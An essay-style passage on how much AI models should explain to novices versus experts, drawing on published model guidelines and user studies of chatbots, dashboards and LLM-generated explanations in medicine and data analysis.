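The developer of an LLM assistant has to make some version of this choice for every answer. The defaults in the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That line does not specify how the balance between thoroughness and efficiency should differ between a beginner and an expert.

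OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that removed outdated guidance for models older than the current "reasoning" type and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Experts can also use information about a model's capabilities and limits, since knowing a subject does not tell them where a model is likely to fail. But published guidance only partly describes what users see. OpenAI says in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

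Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) starts from the broader aim that its model Claude should be "genuinely helpful to the people it works with". In the published instructions for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic has the model suggest, when relevant, that people specify the length or format they want. This is explanation on request, which works best for people who know what to ask for. None of these passages explains how a model should work out what its reader already knows. Explaining too much can mislead readers as well as waste their time, because longer answers tend to make people more confident even when the answers are no more accurate.

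Recent research helps developers only indirectly. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either an LLM chatbot or a dashboard of charts for three tasks of increasing complexity. People with the chatbot reported a lower workload overall and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool was consistently better for accuracy.

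People's ratings of their own data skills did not reliably change these results. Task difficulty may therefore be a better guide than user skill to how much to show, although self-ratings measure skill poorly. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the chatbot with charts and evidence that people can check. Their experiment compared two ways of accessing data, so it did not test how much an AI should explain.

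LLMs could also write a different explanation for each reader. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, give the example of an AI that recommends changing a patient's dose. A conventional explanation might read "kidney function +0.15". They propose that an LLM instead explain why the change makes medical sense for this patient, in terms that suit the reader. They drew ten design principles from the research literature and from fieldwork and interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and illustrated them with mock-ups.

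Meske and colleagues' approach sometimes puts a plausible account ahead of the details of the algorithm. That could save a nurse a lot of effort, but a medically sensible reason may not be the reason the AI recommended the dose. If the AI actually relied on a data-entry error, a well-written medical explanation would hide the error she needed to know about. Meske and colleagues recognise this danger and ask how to keep such explanations faithful.

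### Misjudging the expert

A system that adapts to skill has to measure it first, which is difficult even for researchers. When Naqvi and colleagues first advertised their study, they received 400 responses with high scores on the test of AI knowledge. In interviews, they found that most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Almost everyone also rated their own knowledge highly, so self-ratings did not help. The researchers had to start again and recruit through university newsletters, professional groups and people they trusted. An assistant that guesses someone's expertise from a job title or a few technical words has much less evidence than these researchers had.

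One of the two mistakes may also do more harm than the other. In the earlier example, a novice lost far more without the explanation than an expert lost by reading it, so a system should hide it only when the user is very likely to be an expert.

Skill also varies within one person's work. A cardiologist may be an expert on most of her patients' symptoms but close to a novice on a rare drug interaction. A profile that labels her an expert would hide the explanation in both cases.

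Even if the system correctly judges that a user is an expert, a shorter explanation could remove the part that only an expert can use. Suppose an AI recommends a higher dose, and the dose looks right for the diagnosis. If the explanation mentions that the AI assumed normal kidney function, a doctor who has just seen a blood test showing poor kidney function can reject the recommendation. A novice might read the same line and not see the problem. In the drone-planning experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's reasons were probably useful in the same way.

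Showing that line only when the doctor asks for it may not be enough. Many of the expert data scientists stopped consulting some charts once they felt they understood enough, and Naqvi and colleagues report that the novices, who explored more openly, found unusual cases that the experts overlooked. A designer who wants to save an expert's time should first cut what the expert already knows, such as general background and evidence she has just seen. The AI's assumptions and the data it lacked should be among the last things cut, because the expert cannot work them out from her knowledge of the task.
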